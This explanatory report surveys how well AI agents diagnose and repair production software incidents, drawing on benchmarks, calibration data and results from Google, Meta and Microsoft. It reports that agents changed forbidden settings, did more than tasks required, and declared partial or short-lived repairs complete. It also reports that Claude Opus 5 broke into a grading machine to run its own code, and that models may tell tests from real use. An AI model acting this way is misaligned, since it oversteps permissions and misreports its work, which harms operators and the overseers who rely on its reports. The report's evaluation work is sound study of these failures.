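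The chance of a mistake also grows over a long investigation. If an agent had to make ten independent judgements and got each one right 95% of the time, it would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Even a model that is usually right at each step can therefore reach the wrong diagnosis fairly often.

Rootly's own results suggest that answering knowledge questions and finding root causes are different abilities. In Rootly's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% on the knowledge test and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.7%. The gap was 16 points on questions about storage security. But the two models found root causes about equally well on a set of real incidents. Rootly has not released that set, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

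### Right answers on weak evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having checked it. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues listed the facts needed to connect each symptom to its cause, allowing for different ways of finding them. They then checked whether the agent had looked at those facts.

On the smaller system, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases but gathered complete evidence in only 39%. Almost half of its correct diagnoses (33% of all cases) came without complete evidence. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar gap for the same benchmark, with a correct diagnosis in 76% of cases and complete evidence in 38%. Those figures probably come from an earlier version of the benchmark's paper.

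In one case, a shipping service had stopped receiving requests. Kubernetes uses labels to find the programs behind a service, and this service was set to match the label "shipping_service" while the programs were labeled "shippingservice". The agent found that the service had matched no programs and read the label it was set to match. It correctly reported a mismatch, but it never checked the label on the programs.

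To check whether their lists of required facts were too strict, the researchers examined 100 investigations in which three models had reached the right answer without complete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped as soon as it saw a telling error message or event. In another 22, the agent had guessed while the evidence still fitted more than one cause. In only five had it established the cause by a valid route that the researchers had not anticipated.

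It is sometimes reasonable to stop investigating at an error message that suggests the cause. Experienced engineers do it too, and during an outage a quick answer that is usually right may be more useful than a slow proof. But the repair sometimes depends on a fact the investigation skipped. In another case, an agent correctly blamed a wrong database port after it saw that connections to port 34001 failed. It never checked which port the database used, 3306, so it could not have known the correct setting. The connections could also have failed because the database had stopped. The next section covers how often a correct diagnosis leads to a correct repair.

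A more thorough investigation can close some of these gaps. On the smaller system, GLM-5.1 gathered complete evidence in 68% of cases in the simple loop and 83% inside Codex, where it used more than twice as much text per case. In about a fifth of cases, however, the small model Qwen3-14B gathered all the necessary evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model on the ORCA-bench benchmark invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

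### Mistaking correlation for cause

In March 2026, Anthropic engineer Palcuie described one recurring mistake in detail at a software conference in London. When Claude answers a user, Anthropic's servers store intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. If the servers lose the cache, they suddenly have to reprocess many conversations.

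On a graph, requests then roughly double when errors appear, and both fall together. Palcuie says that whenever he showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers. The extra requests resulted from the lost cache, much as the extra calls in the payment incident came from retries, not new customers.

Palcuie had corrected Claude six or seven times. He says that writing the explanation into its standing instructions fixes this case, but that Claude will still confuse correlation with cause in other situations. He expects the same wrong answer to persuade a new colleague, because the graph does look like a surge in demand.

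Other agents make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a type of failure in which the agent creates its own misleading evidence. It tests a connection on the wrong port, the connection fails, and the agent treats this as a fault in the live system. Shan and Ratchford report that an early agent at Datadog ran 12 queries on a delay in a messaging system. One query revealed the cause, but the agent's final summary blamed more alarming errors in another service.

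A correlation can still be a useful lead. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a burst of server errors. Claude found a bug in image processing, then noticed that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images. Those accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created at a rate of nine a minute, and Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says that on his own he would have reported an ordinary bug and not called the team that deals with account abuse.

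Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes another success. About 44 tests for a new service had stopped running, and Claude found that they stopped when somebody turned on a feature that morning. These are anecdotes from Claude's maker, so they can't show how often Claude is right. Palcuie's criticism is perhaps more informative than the praise, since his employer has little reason to exaggerate Claude's mistakes.

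### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

An engineer could cope with a tool that is wrong 30% of the time if it reliably flagged the diagnoses that were likely to be wrong. A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a tool diagnoses 100 incidents:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
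|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives more weight to groups with more answers:

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points

The tool is overconfident when it claims to be nearly certain, which is also when an engineer is least likely to check.

A confidence figure can be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which diagnoses to check. The tool in the table is right 62 times out of 100. If it reported 62% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the figure would be the same for right and wrong diagnoses.

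A tool can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a particular kind of fault. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 68% of all faults on Wang and colleagues' larger system. If it had stated 68% confidence each time, it would have looked perfectly calibrated overall. But it would have been underconfident about the easy faults, where it was right 88% of the time, and badly overconfident about the hard ones, where it was never right. A company that uses a confidence threshold to decide when a tool may act alone would need to check calibration separately for each kind of fault.

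The benchmarks give some indirect evidence about whether models detect their own uncertainty. Tran and colleagues checked 375 diagnoses from three models by hand and found 276 wrong. The models declined to give a cause in only 16 of those 276 cases, even though the summaries often contained too little information to identify one. Another 84 wrong answers contained invented or false details.

The same study ranked each model's answers by the model's own confidence. On most measures, the best of the top five answers was closer to the engineers' explanation than the top-ranked answer was, so confidence did not reliably identify the best answer. This comparison is based on wording, however, so it is weak evidence of whether the cause was right.

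Palcuie's team asks Claude to express uncertainty in words instead of percentages. When Claude drafts an account of an incident, the team tells it to leave a to-do note for a human wherever it is unsure, and they don't treat the document as official until someone has resolved every note. Palcuie says Claude can recognise some of its own uncertainty this way, but not all of it. He asks colleagues to review a draft before sharing it, because Claude tends to settle on a single root cause too quickly and the draft can still read convincingly.

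## How often does the proposed fix work, and what else does it break?

In tests published in 2026, the best AI agents repaired roughly 60% to 80% of the faults that researchers planted. Scores were lower when the testers also checked whether the repair lasted and whether the agent had damaged anything else. Agents often chose the wrong repair for a fault they had diagnosed correctly. Some made the right repair within minutes, then stopped too soon or spoiled it with further changes.

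### Right diagnosis, wrong repair

In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied the step from diagnosis to repair. They planted eight kinds of fault in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop that runs on Kubernetes, and recorded 302 incidents. Each model received the logs, metrics and system state, then named the faulty service and the kind of fault and proposed a repair. A repair counted as valid only if the operation and its target suited the incident and it included any detail the operation needed, such as a new memory limit.

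Five models using retrieval, which adds looked-up material to the prompt, named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when they correctly identified both the service and the kind of fault, their repairs were invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases.

In one of the faults, the researchers broke the DNS lookup that the shop's cart service uses to translate another service's name into a network address before calling it. A model can correctly report that the cart service has a DNS fault and still recommend restarting the cart service, but after the restart, the same lookup fails with the same error. The valid repair is to fix the lookup for the service that the cart depends on. Similarly, if a bad traffic rule makes requests fail, the operator has to roll back the rule, because a restart leaves it in place.

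None of the five models gave a valid repair for any of the 96 DNS incidents, although each named the right service in at least 88% of them. When a restart or extra capacity was enough, as with crashed programs, overloaded processors and network delays, 92% to 100% of their repairs were valid. Choosing the wrong operation accounted for 68% of all invalid repairs, and choosing the wrong target for only about 1%.

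The models' score of zero on DNS faults probably makes them look worse than they are. Qi and colleagues report that the plans often left out which dependency to repair. An engineer reading the plan might well fill that in, but software that carries out the plan automatically needs that detail. Without the DNS incidents, the best model, GLM, would have had a valid repair about 88% of the time.

The researchers also ran the plans from one model, Qwen, on a live copy of the shop. Of its 302 plans, 146 were valid according to the answer key, and all 146 restored service. The others counted as failures whatever happened in the live run, so the result can't show whether the answer key rejected some repairs that would have worked.

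Another comparison suggests that the models' reasoning added little at this step. The researchers wrote a fixed table with one repair for each kind of fault, such as a restart for every network delay. Given the correct diagnosis, the table produced a valid repair in 59.9% of incidents. GLM did so in 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly.

In *MicroRemed* (2025), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues told each model which service had failed and how, so the model only had to write a repair script, which then ran automatically. The best of nine models, Qwen3-Plus, repaired 30% of the faults in one attempt and 39% when it could inspect the system and retry once. These models are well behind today's best, but wrong diagnoses can't explain their low scores. In *E2E-REME* (2026), the same group trained a model specifically for repair, first on expert examples and then on simulated and real failures.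 It beat all nine general models, so practice at repairing systems seems to teach something that general training had not.

### Repairs that work without a correct diagnosis

An agent can also restore service without knowing what was wrong. On the 90 live problems that Clark and colleagues built, agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the faults. When the diagnosis was right, the repair worked 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and on whether the testers added distracting disturbances. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still worked 22% to 62% of the time.

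Some of these agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied a standard remedy. When the problem persisted, others dropped their first explanation and tried something else. Stratus, a research agent that can undo a failed attempt, had the highest repair rate. In runs without disturbances, it averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

Trial and error does little harm on a test system, but on a live service each failed attempt is another change that customers may notice, and some changes can't be undone. The share of faults that an agent both diagnosed and repaired correctly is therefore a useful second figure. In runs without disturbances, Claude Code repaired 75.6% of the faults but both diagnosed and repaired only 60.7% correctly.

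### A stricter test of recovery

*Incident-Arena*, published by Fu and colleagues in October 2026, has the strictest definition of a repair among these tests. Its 20 tasks run on three applications: a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, a business-management program and an online shop. The agent has an hour, limited permissions and read-only access to metrics and logs. Ten models attempted every task three times at each of their reasoning settings, for 3,000 runs.

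A run must pass two checks. The first measures recovery under load. For three minutes after the agent stops, simulated users keep sending requests, and the response times, error rate and share of successful requests must stay within the limits of a healthy system.

In the second check, the testers restart the affected service, or repeat the event that triggered the fault, to see whether the repair holds. They also confirm that the agent changed only what the task allowed and that protected data and safeguards are intact. This is meant to catch shortcuts. In the payment incident, for example, an agent could make the queue look healthy at once by deleting the 36,000 waiting orders.

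The service recovered under load in 2,129 of the 3,000 runs (71%), but only 1,139 (38%) also passed the second check, on durability and scope. Counting recovery alone would have nearly doubled the number of reported successes.

The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed about 64% of its runs. The table shows each model's average pass rate across all its settings and the estimated chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed.

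| Model | Runs passed | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 10% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 9% |

If GPT-6 Astra had a 59% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row only about 21% of the time (0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59). The actual estimate is 41% because its success rate varies widely between tasks. It passed every run on three tasks and failed every run on four.

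The models also fail on different tasks. In one task, where new records and background jobs both fail, GPT-6 Astra passed all its runs and all three Claude models failed all of theirs. In another, where chat messages become very slow and then storage slows down, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 87% of their runs and GPT-6 Astra passed none. A company that chooses a tool by its average score could therefore get one that does poorly on the faults the company actually has.

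### Why complete fixes still failed

Agents usually found the right place to start quickly, with a median time to the first correct action of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the runs with a usable record, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution. Only 59% of those runs passed, and the other 672 failed despite the complete fix.

In about half of the 672, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. Sometimes a restart was still in progress or a backlog was still draining. More often, the fault had left damage that the fix did not clear, such as duplicated records. An agent would make the same mistake in the payment incident if it reported success at 14:24, when the rollback had finished but the queue of orders was still full.

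In most of the other half, the agent failed the check on durability and scope, often because it kept making changes. In 145 runs, it moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38 runs, it corrected the size of a connection pool (the set of database connections that programs share) but then raised it above the permitted maximum.

When the agent made no further changes after applying the complete fix, the run passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% when it kept making changes. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. This is consistent with the finding that agents stop too early, because waiting for a queue to drain does no harm, while adjusting more settings in the meantime can. Fu and colleagues conclude that an agent should check the service under load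 and otherwise leave a working fix alone. The extra changes may not have caused all the failures, since an agent may also have kept working because it could see that something was still wrong.

#### Partial repairs declared complete

Twelve of the tasks contain more than one fault. In one, users can't delete records because the database permissions are wrong, and background jobs fail because their queue is misconfigured. An agent that restores the permissions will see deletions work again and may stop there. Across these tasks, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs. They reported that the repair was complete in 549 of those runs, and 15 of the 595 passed.

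In a small side experiment, the researchers altered one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after a single test write to the database succeeded in the gap before the fault returned. A second test a few seconds later would probably have exposed the problem.

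*DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in database repairs. Agents tended to stop once the obvious blockage had cleared, without checking whether the database was back to normal speed. *InfraBench* (2026), which tested 18 agent configurations on infrastructure tasks, also reports that agents often restored function but left later obligations unresolved.

#### Forbidden settings and short-lived repairs

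In 448 of the roughly 1,900 failed runs in *Incident-Arena*, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. More than half of these changes affected a part of the system other than the one with the fault. In 51 runs the agent changed protected settings on the database server. The agent can't see the checks, so in some runs it may have broken a limit it couldn't have known about. But real companies also have unwritten limits, and a new engineer would usually ask before changing the database server.

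In 782 failed runs, the repair was working when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. This can happen, for example, when the agent changes a setting in a running program but not in the file the program reads at startup. The service then works until somebody restarts it, perhaps weeks later, and the original fault returns.

#### Does more reasoning help?

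Most current models let the user choose how long they reason before acting. For the eight models with five such settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. With only 20 tasks, the true effect could range from a small loss to a gain of about 14 percentage points. Longer reasoning may do little for an agent that has already found the fix and needs to wait for the service to recover.

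Newer models helped. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% of its runs, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5, and cost slightly less per run.

### Vague instructions and wrong targets

An agent can also do damage by carrying out a sensible operation on the wrong target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when the instructions are vague. The researchers wrote 69 tasks based on documented incidents, security flaws and tool behaviour. The tasks are routine operations, such as restarting a test service, rolling back a release or silencing a known alert. Each has one correct action and 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how much damage a mistake could do.

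The researchers switched off confirmation, so the agents could act without asking anyone. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. The figure was 27% to 46% of all runs, including those in which the agent stopped or asked a question.

How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. Agents that acted chose a wrong target 10% of the time when the instruction named the exact object, and 75% of the time when it used the vaguest wording, such as "the old one" where several objects fitted. A vague description of the action did less harm, because an agent that knew which object to change could often work out what the user wanted. Even when the target was fully named, agents did more than necessary in 31% of the runs in which they acted.

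The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage, though a good engineer surely would be. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the task affected a contained test area and in 64.0% when it affected a shared or production system.

Agents did worst on the kinds of task that self-healing tools perform. They exceeded the necessary scope in 60% of runs on deployments and traffic, and in 77% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The figure was below 40% for every other kind of task. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls. A change to a traffic rule or an alert setting can affect every service that uses it, whereas deleting an old branch of code affects one object.

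Some agents asked for clarification much more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2%. The rate also depended on the surrounding software. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs inside Codex but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, another coding tool, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run.

These rates probably overstate the danger for a monitoring tool in normal use. Two of the three models are small, the tests used imitations of the heavier services, and an alert usually names the service in trouble. An engineer who has to approve each action might also catch a wrong target. But people write vague messages during an outage, such as "Roll back the bad release" when three releases went out that afternoon.

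### Comparison with human experts

The clearest comparison between automated and human repair comes from databases. Fu and colleagues report that human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios in DBA-Bench, a 2026 test by Chen and colleagues on live PostgreSQL databases, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The administrators were working in their own specialty, so the gap may differ for other kinds of system. Fu and colleagues did not test engineers on their own 20 tasks, so their results don't show how far a 64% pass rate is from what a good engineer would achieve in an hour.

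More recent results on databases are better but still show large gaps. In November 2026, Zhao, Kang and colleagues tested agents on 454 faults in PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. GPT-6 Astra came first with 56 points out of 100, and the best agent using any other model scored 45. These points are not a success rate. If *r* is the time a set of queries takes after the repair divided by the time it took before the fault, a repaired database that is no faster than before gets:

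repair score = 80 − 10 × (*r* − 1)

A database that returns to its normal speed therefore gets 80 points, and one that still takes twice as long gets 70. The score is zero if queries fail or take at least eight times as long as normal, and it can rise above 80 if the agent makes them faster than normal. The repair counts for 70% of the total and the written diagnosis for 30%, so an agent that restored every database to its normal speed and wrote perfect diagnoses would score 86. The researchers deliberately picked faults that an older agent had handled badly, so the test is harder than ordinary database trouble.

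Being able to work on the live database seems to matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra scored 56 and 52 in two agents that could run a command, see the result and adjust. It scored about 20 in each of two older designs, where it wrote a diagnostic report and a separate step turned the report into a repair script. The designs differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that a recommendation is much less reliable when the tool can't test it and see the effect. Limiting a tool to advice is safest, but it also removes this useful feedback.

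In one failed case, an unfinished transaction was blocking other work in a movie database while several programs kept submitting large updates. GPT-6 Astra cleared the blockage by ending database sessions, but the programs reconnected and continued, and the agent spent four of its ten steps on this kind of cleanup. An experienced administrator who reviewed the case objected that ending active sessions could disrupt legitimate work. The administrator would have traced the updates to the program sending them, agreed a plan with its owners and then checked the database's settings for remaining causes of slowness. The agent could have done some of this from the database, but there were no owners for it to consult.

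### How well the tests match real incidents

Most of these faults are artificial. Qi et al. and Zhang, Zhai et al. create all or most of theirs with Chaos Mesh, a tool for deliberately disturbing a system. Clark et al. object that such tools produce symptoms, such as lost network traffic, without an underlying defect, so the true repair is to switch off the tool. Their own test introduces actual defects, such as a wrong port number or a disk that returns errors.

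A weak grader can make agents look better than they are. In ITBench, an earlier test, a repair counts as successful when the alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a program that only restarts services repeatedly can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. *MicroRemed* has a similar weakness. If the planted fault is an overloaded processor in one service, the grader checks only that service's processor, so an agent could pass even if its repair broke something else.

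An early version of *Incident-Arena* left out information that the agent needed to submit its work, and Claude Opus 5 responded by breaking into the grading machine and running its own code there. Fu and colleagues fixed the flaw before the reported runs, but an agent that behaves like this under pressure is also a concern on a live system.

Models may also be able to distinguish tests from real use. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript of each, would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time. A model that classifies a task as a likely test might act more carefully than usual, or take risks because nothing real appears to be at stake. To reduce this problem, Fu's team kept their instructions short and wrote them in the plain style of a colleague's message.

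*Incident-Arena* is too small to show reliably whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 is better. It has 20 tasks, and 13 of them use the same chat application. The researchers estimate that on other tasks of this kind, GPT-6 Astra's average pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 74%, and Claude Opus 5.5's anywhere from 39% to 69%.

Finally, *Incident-Arena* and the test by Clark and colleagues always contain something to repair. On-call engineers also receive false alarms, and the right response is to leave the system alone. Neither test can measure how often an agent would try to repair a healthy service. Restarting or reconfiguring one at a busy time could cause an outage.

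## Do the tools shorten outages in real operations?

Testing a tool on planted faults can show what it is able to repair, but not whether a company that uses it has shorter outages. Zhao and colleagues therefore sort the evidence for each tool into five grades in their 2026 survey.

| Grade | What the researchers did | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Described a design without testing it | That the design is feasible |
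| E1 | Tested the tool on public or constructed data, including planted faults | How it compares with other tools |
| E2 | Ran it on records of past production incidents | How it handles realistic faults, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | Deployed it, or studied engineers using it | That people use it |
| E4 | Compared recovery and side effects in production | Whether it improves outcomes |

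The grade applies only to the part of the tool that the researchers tested. If a company uses a tool's data collector every day but has tested the tool's diagnoses only on old incidents, the diagnoses count as E2. Nearly all the benchmark scores in the previous two sections are E1.

Zhao and colleagues then audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only give advice, six investigate with read-only access, and two can change a live system. Microsoft tested one of those two, Nissist, in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The other, Stratus, has run only on benchmarks. Neither has E4 evidence. Twelve systems reach E3, but mostly for advice or investigation.

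The audit found no system that researchers had evaluated under approve-then-act, although AWS's agent makes changes this way and Microsoft recommends it for production incidents. Zhao and colleagues explain that there is less evidence on tools with more authority because a trial of a tool that acts exposes real customers to its mistakes.

### Results from Google and Meta

Google and Meta have published production results for internal tools that are not among the 22. Google's Incident Hypothesis gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and suggests how to check it. Google ran an A/B test, presumably choosing at random which incidents got the tool. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that mean time to mitigate was 10% lower with the tool.

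This is the best evidence that a language model's advice shortens incidents. The average should include any time engineers lost to wrong hypotheses. But the paper gives neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error, so the true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller.

The same paper credits another tool, Investigation Dashboards, with a reduction of about 44% "for supported incidents". The dashboards assemble the relevant graphs and records for each incident and run more than a hundred automated checks that Google's product teams wrote. Supported incidents are presumably those the checks cover. The paper describes no comparison group, and teams may well write checks first for familiar faults, which are easier to fix anyway. The effect across all incidents would also be smaller. If the dashboards supported a quarter of incidents, and those lasted as long as the rest, a 44% reduction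 would lower the overall average by 11%.

Meta reports a larger effect. Its agent Diviner investigates incidents in the systems that recommend and rank content, and leaves the repair to engineers. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues found in *Diviner* (2026) that the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter when engineers had Diviner's help (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). That figure comes from groups whose experts had written instructions for investigating their own services. In groups without such instructions, the reduction was between 0% and 10%.

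Local knowledge probably explains part of this difference. But teams that write instructions may also have better monitoring or more repetitive incidents. The confidence interval covers only random variation, not these differences between teams. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is observational and may reflect the mix of incidents or the staffing. Their simplest comparison, between all assisted and unassisted incidents, shows an even larger gap, with the median assisted incident taking about a third as long as the median unassisted one.

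They also estimated that the work engineers did before mitigation fell by only about 15%, which is another reason for caution. Either Diviner saved mostly waiting time, for example while experts from other teams joined, or some of the 52% reduction in time to mitigate comes from differences between the incidents.

Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Partial help can still save time, because an engineer who knows that the database is healthy doesn't need to wake the database team. For memory leaks and similar resource shortages, which would include the payment incident, Diviner found the exact cause in only 30% of cases.

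Diviner's median investigation takes about 15 minutes. If it had started with the payment alarm at 14:03, it would have finished at about 14:18, just as the engineer approved the rollback. A useful first hypothesis would have helped more, because it takes a median of seven minutes. Meta has recently started to launch Diviner on early warning signs, before symptoms are bad enough to open an incident. In matched incidents, this made the results available a median of about half an hour sooner. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure whether the incidents also ended sooner.

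All these results are for tools that inform an engineer. Google says AI Operator, which can also carry out repairs, has run on thousands of incidents, but Google gives no figure for its effect on outages.

### Narya's fifteen months at Microsoft

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found is older and does not involve a language model. It comes from Narya, the Microsoft system that predicts which host machines will fail and picks one of a few actions. Narya had been running in production for 15 months when Levy and colleagues reported on it in 2020. They compared it with the fixed plan Microsoft had used before.

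Their measure was the annual interruption rate, which counts how often customers' virtual machines restart or stop responding:

rate = interruptions ÷ total days of virtual machine operation × 365 × 100

If 1,000 virtual machines run for 30 days with five interruptions, the rate is 5 ÷ 30,000 × 36,500, or about six interruptions a year for every 100 machines.

In March 2020, Narya reduced the interruption rate by 26% across nine experiments on different types of failure. Always choosing the best action for each type would have reduced it by 35%. In other months the reduction was mostly between 20% and 40%. These percentages apply only to the hardware-related failures that Narya targeted, so the effect on all interruptions in Azure was smaller.

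This measurement was possible because Narya had only a few actions to choose from. It could try them at random on many similar hosts and count the interruptions that followed each one. An agent that devises a new repair for each incident rarely uses the same repair twice, so there is usually nothing similar to compare it with.

One experiment concerned an error that sometimes meant broken hardware and sometimes cleared up by itself. Microsoft's old plan always ended by taking the host out of service. Narya returned some hosts to use instead, and after 15 days the results were better. The new action prevented about half of the interruptions from that type of failure once Microsoft adopted it everywhere.

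The experiments also showed that a soft reboot, which restarts a host's operating system while preserving its virtual machines, did not work for certain disk errors. The engineers had expected it to help after some promising offline tests, but it failed on all 51 hosts where Narya tried it because they did not meet the conditions it required.

Narya's apparent savings jumped in July 2020, when one prediction rule began to flag many healthy hosts after a firmware update. The old plan would have disrupted those hosts, so Narya looked much better by comparison. Levy and colleagues corrected the figure because Microsoft would probably have repaired the old plan if it had still been using it. A company that compares a new tool with a process it no longer maintains could overstate the tool's savings in the same way without noticing.

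Narya is only indirect evidence about today's agents because it prevents interruptions rather than shortening them, and it handles failing machines, not faulty software. It caught about half of the relevant failures, and about one in five of its warnings was wrong. Ozturk and colleagues report that its successor further reduced reboots by more than 36%, but they don't describe how Microsoft measured this.

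### Two accounts from daily use

Engineers' own accounts show how teams use the tools but can't establish whether the tools shorten outages. The team that runs the service behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses a Kiro agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's answers were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

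That diagnosis left two possibilities, a software bug or a problem with adding capacity, and the engineer had to decide which to pursue. Somarouthu does not report when service returned to normal, so the example shows a fast investigation but not necessarily a short outage. The team also chose this case from thousands of completed runs.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, which makes most of its work safe to repeat or run in parallel. The agent can therefore do searches that a tired engineer would probably skip. In one incident, an alarm seemed to show that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent matched every error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two isolated groups of servers, which led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system. The team has also stored hundreds of corrections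 from engineers and adds them to every later session, although Somarouthu admits that this learning process has sometimes failed.

Krafton, the company behind the video game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, reports a much larger improvement. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, its mean time to repair fell from 53.5 to 10.3 minutes, and its mean time to detect fell from 8.8 to 1.6 minutes. Krafton had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to early June.

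Krafton uses AI to search for causes across several systems and to draft reports and runbooks, but it has also spent nine years improving its incident response. It replaced five monitoring tools with one and recorded who owns each piece of code. Krafton engineer Junghun Kim attributes the improvement to this response platform, "not some sort of AI magic". Kim said this at a conference held by Datadog, which sells AI tools for incidents, so the audience would probably have preferred to hear AI given the credit.

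### Why makers' figures mislead

Krafton's numbers would make an AI tool look impressive, because a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. Companies also often buy a reliability tool after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they buy.

Chance alone can greatly change the average length of incidents, because some last much longer than others. If Krafton's average of 10.3 minutes covers its 24 incidents in 2026, they lasted about 247 minutes in total. An additional incident lasting four hours would nearly double the average.

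*Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report by Davidovič published by Google, uses simulations to test how often this kind of noise hides a real improvement. The simulations drew on incident data from three companies, and the simulated improvement always worked. Even so, mean time to repair appeared to get worse in 38% of simulations for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third, according to a summary by Blameless. The third company had the most data, with 609 incidents in 2019, according to slides by Nash (2022). The others had 173 and 103. Davidovič concludes that such averages are a poor way to judge whether a new product or process has helped.

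Makers can also choose which incidents to count. A tool might decline difficult incidents or pass them to an engineer, leaving the easy ones in its record. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many incidents the tool could have handled as well as how many it attempted.

Easy cases can also lower an average without shortening any outage. Suppose a company has ten outages a month that last an hour each. It installs a tool that restarts programs after minor faults, which nobody had recorded as incidents before. The tool logs 30 such faults a month and fixes each in four minutes. Mean time to repair falls 70%, from 60 minutes to 18, although the ten outages still last an hour each. In a conference talk, Datadog engineers de Vesine and Luck warn that mean recovery times and raw incident counts create "spurious insights and perverse incentives".

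Mean time to mitigate can even improve while customers are worse off. In the payment incident, the rollback ended the problem after 24 minutes of slow payments. If a tool instead restarted the payment service and restored it five minutes after each alarm, each incident would last eight minutes, and mean time to mitigate would fall to a third. But the leak would return an hour after every restart. If nobody fixed it, customers would face about 21 incidents each day, with nearly three hours of slow payments in total.

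A company could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which incidents get the tool, then counting every eligible incident, along with repeat failures and any damage the tool causes. Small companies may have too few incidents for this to work. Google says it can run such tests because of its size.

### Outages that automation caused or prolonged

Automation can also cause incidents, and these rarely appear in a tool's performance figures. Courtney Nash runs the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 incident reports. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), Nash searched the collection for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing", then narrowed the 459 results to 189. Nash recorded what automation did in each incident, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or helping to solve it.

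People had to intervene to resolve 75% of these incidents. Nash also found that automation often plays several competing roles in the same incident. In the payment case, for example, an automatic alarm revealed the problem and automatic retries made it worse.

When software repairs a fault by itself, there is often no outage and nothing to report, so the collection contains few of automation's successes and the 75% figure is not automation's overall failure rate. The study also looked at automation in general, not specifically at AI. It does show that companies still need engineers who can take over.

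The AWS outage of October 2025 shows how automation can start an outage and hinder recovery. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so the system can keep working if one copy fails.

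Late on 19 October, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the new plan with its older one. The clean-up deleted that older plan, which left DynamoDB's main address in the region with no servers behind it. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers corrected it by hand.

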